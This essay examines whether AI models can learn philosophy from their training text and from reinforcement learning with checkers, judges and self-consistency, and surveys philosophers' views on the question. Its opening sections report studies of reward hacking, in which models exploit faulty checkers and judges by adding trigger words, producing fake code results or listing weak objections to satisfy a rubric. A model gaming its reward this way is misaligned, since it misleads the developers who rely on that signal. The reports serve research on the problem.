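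The formula no longer describes the outcome if the errors depend on something the model can control. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, one model reached about 86% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy stalled at about 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run, followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

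Rejecting correct answers did less harm. One checker rejected every answer in English, so a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

Models exploited an error most readily if they already produced the trigger fairly often. The outcome also depended on whether the trigger tended to accompany good or bad answers. Rare triggers that accompanied bad answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit them.

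A checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. Judges from a single school of thought could similarly bias a model learning philosophy, because their errors would favour the same conclusions and the model could learn to argue for those conclusions.

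### Replacing the checker with a judge

In fields with no answer key, developers can have a second model judge the answers, often using a rubric (a list of criteria). Training on expert marks can improve this judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on a few hundred marked critiques from Cooper and colleagues' dataset. In the longest run, its error on new critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. In one test group, the untrained model gave 29% of the worst model-written critiques at least 0.9 out of 1. After a shorter training run, it gave none of them a mark that high. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it had learned more than the exact phrasing of bad critiques.

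This judge has not yet been used to reward models, and its developers expect models to exploit it. Models have already exploited other judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a typical opening phrase. After a model trained with that judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:".

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to study this by planting known biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments of this kind in which models learned to exploit six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. The models took longer to find biases that were less related to the task.

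A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges gave less undeserved credit, but judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's. For example, a philosophy rubric that gave credit for considering objections might teach a model to list weak objections and answer them.

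Another approach is to train judges by reinforcement learning. *J1* turns judging into a checkable task, so a judge can receive rewards for correct verdicts even on prompts with no checkable answer. In philosophy, someone would still have to decide which verdicts are correct.

### Rewarding agreement and consistency

A model can also grade its own work. One method has it answer each question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. This can work even if the most common answer is usually wrong. In one case Gupta and Joshi report, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the most common answer is wrong and the others are scattered among different mistakes, most of those others correctly get no reward.

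This protection can disappear as training makes the model's answers more alike. In a longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. The model's answers increasingly matched one another, including when they were wrong.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use a broader kind of consistency. Their method searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels for many claims at once. It scores each set as

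score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability is high if the pretrained model can confidently predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

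Llama models trained on the labels the method found did almost as well as those trained on the correct labels. They were right 90.9% of the time on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0%, and 77.0% of the time when checking solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 78.1%. Some of the TruthfulQA result may come from differences in wording between its true and false answers, but the mathematics result suggests that the models already had a usable representation of correctness.

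The method can only find concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues also tested it on pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

As with ACCoRD's checks, a false set of beliefs can be as consistent as a true one. In 1950 a biologist would have said that human body cells have 48 chromosomes, that eggs and sperm have 24 each, and that fertilisation therefore produces a cell with 48. The true figures are 46, 23 and 46. Neither set contains a contradiction, and within each set, any one figure lets you work out the others. Only the probabilities the model learned in pretraining could give one set a higher score, and a model trained on the biology of 1950 would assign a higher probability to 48.

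*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods that supports this point. It treats the pretrained model as the starting assumption about which answers are likely, and argues that no better one is available in practice. But that assumption comes from the written record, including its shared errors. If pretraining has taught a model to recognise bad arguments, consistency training might still help with philosophy by making the model apply that ability more reliably. The model would still have no independent way to find out where its standards were mistaken.

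A few outside checks can help a lot. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it at half the steps. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped a self-marking model from collapsing, provided the researchers chose those problems carefully.

Philosophy allows some checks, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But a proof checker can confirm only that a formal statement follows, not that the statement captures the original question. It could accept the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs without testing whether one of the premises is already a moral claim.

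## The dispute over whether philosophy can be learned from its own record

In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason to expect models to overcome gaps and mistakes in their training text. He said that true statements belong to a "relatively simple web of truth", while lies don't fit in with everything else that is true. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) accepts that models could in principle overcome such flaws this way in a subject like geography. But he argues that this would work less well in ethics, where the truths may not form a web.

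### Filling gaps and correcting errors

Queloz's argument depends on two properties. Statements are consistent if they don't contradict each other, and coherent if they also support each other, so that you can infer some from the rest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single x. If you know the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could fill gaps in its record in the same way.

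Coherence can also expose errors. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. However consistent the story is, it will probably contradict something the detective has established independently.

But the detective needs that independent fact. Krestnikov's models mostly failed to reject a consistent false rule, and the false figures of 48 and 24 chromosomes fitted together as well as the true ones. Queloz recognises that rival webs can be equally coherent and suggests using authoritative sources to choose between them, but philosophers don't agree on which sources are authoritative. The method is therefore weak in much of philosophy, even where the truth is fully systematic. For example, a physicalist and a dualist both believe there is one true account of the mind, and each can make their own account coherent.

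### When values conflict

The argument about ethics relies on value pluralism, a view associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists think there are many distinct values, some of which conflict by their nature, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. They therefore don't expect truths about value to form a single system. If a model finds two incompatible claims about where Prague is, it should conclude that at least one is false. But if honesty requires telling a friend the truth and kindness requires keeping quiet, both claims may be right, and a person who acts on one may reasonably regret overriding the other. Training a model to drop either claim for consistency would worsen its understanding of ethics.

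Many philosophers reject pluralism. Utilitarians recognise only one basic value, and Kantians hold that real duties never conflict. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, 32% deontology, which includes Kant's theory, and 37% virtue ethics (they could choose more than one). So whether a model can rely on coherence in ethics depends on whether pluralism is true, which is unsettled in the written record.

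A second objection is that the conflict is itself a truth a model could learn. "Honesty counts in favour of telling my friend, and kindness counts against it" is no more contradictory than "the flat is cheap, and it is a long way from work". A contradiction arises only if someone adds that, all things considered, I both ought and ought not to tell my friend.

Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that represents such conflicts. Its developers trained it on about 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant ones and estimates whether each of the rest counts for or against the act. Queloz argues that representing a conflict doesn't help a model infer what its training text left out. GPT-4 wrote Kaleido's training examples, and Kaleido is no better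 able than GPT-4 to correct their omissions.

This reply shows that Kaleido hasn't solved the problem, but it doesn't show that ethics offers too few connections to learn from. Pluralists deny that one formula covers every case, but they can accept that similar cases support similar verdicts. If you may break a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you may presumably break it for an injured neighbour. A model could fill many gaps this way, much as a judge reasons from precedents. Moral particularists, who doubt that general principles can capture morality, would trust such inferences less, but generalists outnumbered them by 55% to 34% in the PhilPapers survey.

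Queloz also argues that however good a model's advice is, the person receiving it still has to decide whether to act on it. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, for example, has to discover what matters most to them. That is a reason not to hand such decisions to a model, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn ethics from text, since human advisers have the same limitation.

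### Recognising good philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on decision theory, is pessimistic for a different reason. Even if a model learns good philosophy in pretraining, its developers and users may fail to elicit it. Dai thinks people produce a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise the good kind, so users wouldn't know which philosophers to ask a model to emulate, and raters wouldn't know which answers to reward. Post-training might even replace sound reasoning with arguments that look good to the raters.

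Queloz cites a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the ethics column in *The New York Times*. If Dai is right, this is weak evidence that the model reasons well about ethics, because advice that only seemed thoughtful could get the same ratings.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) also gives a reason philosophy might be hard to learn from text. Philosophers propose ideas, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both. Dai thought a model might learn to evaluate ideas, but that the record contains too few examples of how people come up with them, and that nobody can observe the changes in a thinker's mind.

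The evidence since then is mixed. Models' verdicts on arguments have moved steadily closer to those of experts, as Dai thought possible. *The Counterexample Game* found that many rounds of objections and repairs did little to improve definitions. But AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture introduced some small new abstractions, so models can propose new ideas at least in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for examples of human thinking, because the model learns from its own attempts. But someone still has to decide which attempts to reward, so Dai's worry about recognising good philosophy remains.

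That worry is overstated when applied to individual arguments. The experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues mostly agreed with one another. Their agreement may reflect a shared outlook, but people seem to be better at recognising a good objection than a true theory.

### One box or two

Dai cites the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as an example of bad philosophy. In this problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if a predictor expected you to take it alone. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer. These figures exclude the 714 respondents who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

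Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. Other groups tend to favour one box, according to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which summarises a review by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about Newcomb's problem, quotes Arif Ahmed's view that one-boxing is as sure to make us rich as water is to make us wet.

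Two-boxers know this and have a serious defence, which is that the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. A friend who could see inside it and wanted you to be rich would tell you to take both boxes, whatever it held. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them more money, not because they chose well. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) adds that some two-boxers don't regard a fully predictable choice as free, so they plan only for the case where their choice is free.

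Judging decision theories by their results also has a drawback. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* describes a "success-first" approach, which assesses a theory by how well it brings about what is valuable. Applied to people's dispositions to choose, it recommends taking only one box even when both are transparent. Someone who could see $1 million in one box would then leave behind the $1,000 they could see in the other, although taking it could no longer lose them the $1 million.

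The popularity of two-boxing is therefore weak evidence that philosophers reason badly. But the dispute supports Dai's broader claim whichever side is right. Unless the problem has no correct answer, many capable people have been wrong about it for decades, and the best arguments against their view haven't persuaded them.

A model would also struggle to use these opinions to decide how confident to be. Among philosophers who picked a side, about 56% favoured taking both boxes, compared with about 78% of decision theorists and fewer than half of the people in most other polls. Following the specialists makes sense if studying decision theory makes people more accurate, but not if it mainly leads them to adopt their teachers' view.

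### Extending concepts to new cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but has written about this in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about what models will be able to do. He sees much of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose you check the time on a clock that, unknown to you, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief about the time is true and you have good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know the time. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963. Philosophers adjust their definitions and their verdicts on cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

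AI researchers face a similar problem when a model has to apply what it has learned to situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith suggests there may be no uniquely correct way to extend some concepts. For instance, our existing moral practices may not determine whether we should use pigs in medical experiments. People need a model that extends their concepts in ways they would endorse. Carlsmith calls this "human-like philosophy".

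If that is the aim, the record is much more useful than it first appears, because it is a good guide to how people argue about morality and revise their views. A model should learn a great deal about both by predicting text, even though centuries of disagreement are a poor guide to which moral theory is true.

Carlsmith separates being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced models to have the ability by default, since a system that is better than people at everything must also be better at philosophy. This follows from the definition of such a system, so it doesn't show what kind of training would produce the ability, or how soon. He thinks the disposition is harder to instill, but that doing so is mostly the same problem as getting models to do other research that experiments can't easily check. He grants that ethics may be harder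 still, because moral theories, unlike forecasts, can't eventually be checked against events. Both he and Dai worry about getting good philosophy out of a model capable of it, so they disagree less than it first seems.

The main difficulty with Carlsmith's account is that people would extend their concepts in different directions. Most European writing from 1700 took slavery for granted. A model would have defended slavery if it reasoned as most of those writers did, but condemned it if it reasoned as the few critics did. Carlsmith accepts that someone has to choose whose way of reasoning a model should follow, but the record can't determine that choice.

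The account also fits some subjects better than others. In the PhilPapers survey, 65% of philosophers thought some fish are conscious and 15% thought none are. Whether a fish feels pain presumably doesn't depend on how people would like to extend the word "conscious", so a model could reason exactly as people do and still be wrong.

### Philosophy papers as training text

Developers could try to make a model better at philosophy by training it on more philosophy textbooks and journals. Some people who want AI to help with safety research think this would teach it little about precise conceptual reasoning. Good examples exist, but selecting them takes good philosophical judgment. Dai also complains that philosophers rarely attack their own ideas at length or argue that confusion is the right response to a question. A model that imitated them might learn to sound confident about unsolved problems.

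Academic philosophers have replied to Dai that this confident tone is a convention that doesn't show how sure the writers are. Philosophers do change their minds. Hilary Putnam was famous for it, and Wesley Salmon gave up an influential theory of causal explanation because of Philip Kitcher's counterexamples. But few people want to publish or read a paper that only withdraws an earlier claim.

This defends philosophers better than it defends using their papers as training text. Leaving out abandoned projects distorts philosophy's written record, much as leaving out non-significant results distorts social science. A model trained on a confident paper may never see its author's later doubts.

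The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science that differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes that, if he is right, an AI able to do the other sciences could do philosophy too, although its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

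In a reply to that essay, Dai objects that philosophy has no formal theory of its own methods. Mathematics has set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations of the data. But chemists made progress long before anyone had formalised science, so the lack of such a theory can't be decisive. A more important difference is that philosophers don't get the kind of feedback engineers do. A bridge may collapse if its engineers use false physics, but nothing comparable happens to people who hold a false theory of free will.

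Williamson's standards might still help developers choose training text. According to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), he prefers precision to profundity, wants formal models that make testable predictions where possible, and welcomes constraints from other disciplines. A developer could select papers by these standards without deciding whose conclusions are right. But a filter might favour the appearance of rigour, as educational filters favour the style of Wikipedia, and it could discard careful work that doesn't suit formal models.

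### What human students have

Each generation of philosophers learns largely from the same record, and a few improve on it. Gettier did so in a three-page paper with no new data. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy*, argues more generally that people have acquired some philosophical knowledge, such as that logical positivism is false, even though evolution didn't select them for it. Models might acquire such knowledge too, particularly if developers train them for it. The essay gives about a 60% chance that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions, and rates current models below PhD students but above most undergraduates.

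The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a confused record makes progress impossible. But most students don't overturn their field's views, and many may simply absorb them. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 18% of philosophy undergraduates favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem and 16% favoured taking two. Among faculty, 21% favoured one and 31% favoured two. The faculty may have learned better arguments, or they may have adopted the prevailing view among decision theorists.

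Students also get criticism of their own work, as when a tutor finds the weak step in an essay and the student tries again. Pretraining doesn't provide this, but post-training can, and experts' marks have already improved a model's judgment of critiques. Because expert criticism is scarce, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers train models to be slightly better than themselves, that those models assess the next generation, and so on. This assumes that graders can recognise work that is better than their own. If each step had an independent 95% chance of rewarding better philosophy instead of more persuasive philosophy, the chance of ten steps all succeeding would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A podcast by Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, raises similar doubts about AIs grading AIs.

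People also have the advantage of experience. Someone who has been in pain or broken a promise knows things about suffering and guilt that they didn't learn from books. Bentham's Bulldog admits that a system that isn't conscious might miss some truths about consciousness, but expects models to pick up many human intuitions from text. Those intuitions seem enough for Gettier's cases, which rely on ordinary judgments about knowledge, but may not be enough for questions about what consciousness is.

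Students can also change their views over many years. Aristotle spent about two decades at Plato's Academy and came to reject Plato's theory of Forms. A model can revise its view during a long session or keep notes for the next one, but thinking about a problem doesn't usually change its parameters. Developers could train it on its revised conclusions, though they would first need to know whether the revisions were improvements.

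Models have read far more mathematics, law and science than any student, and methods from those subjects might help with philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to train AIs to reason in different ways, test them on problems with checkable answers, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. This could rule out many bad ways of reasoning. But two AIs might forecast elections equally well while giving different weight to moral intuitions, and we could not learn which was right about ethics by testing them on more elections.

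Researchers could test the comparison with students directly by asking talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, for counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Its cutoff is more than thirty years before Gettier's paper, and people can usually recognise a good counterexample when they see one. Failure would mean little, because talkie struggles even with school science. But if it succeeded, and the researchers had ruled out leaks of later text into its training data, it would have improved on the definition after learning only from the kind of text that Gettier's teachers had read.
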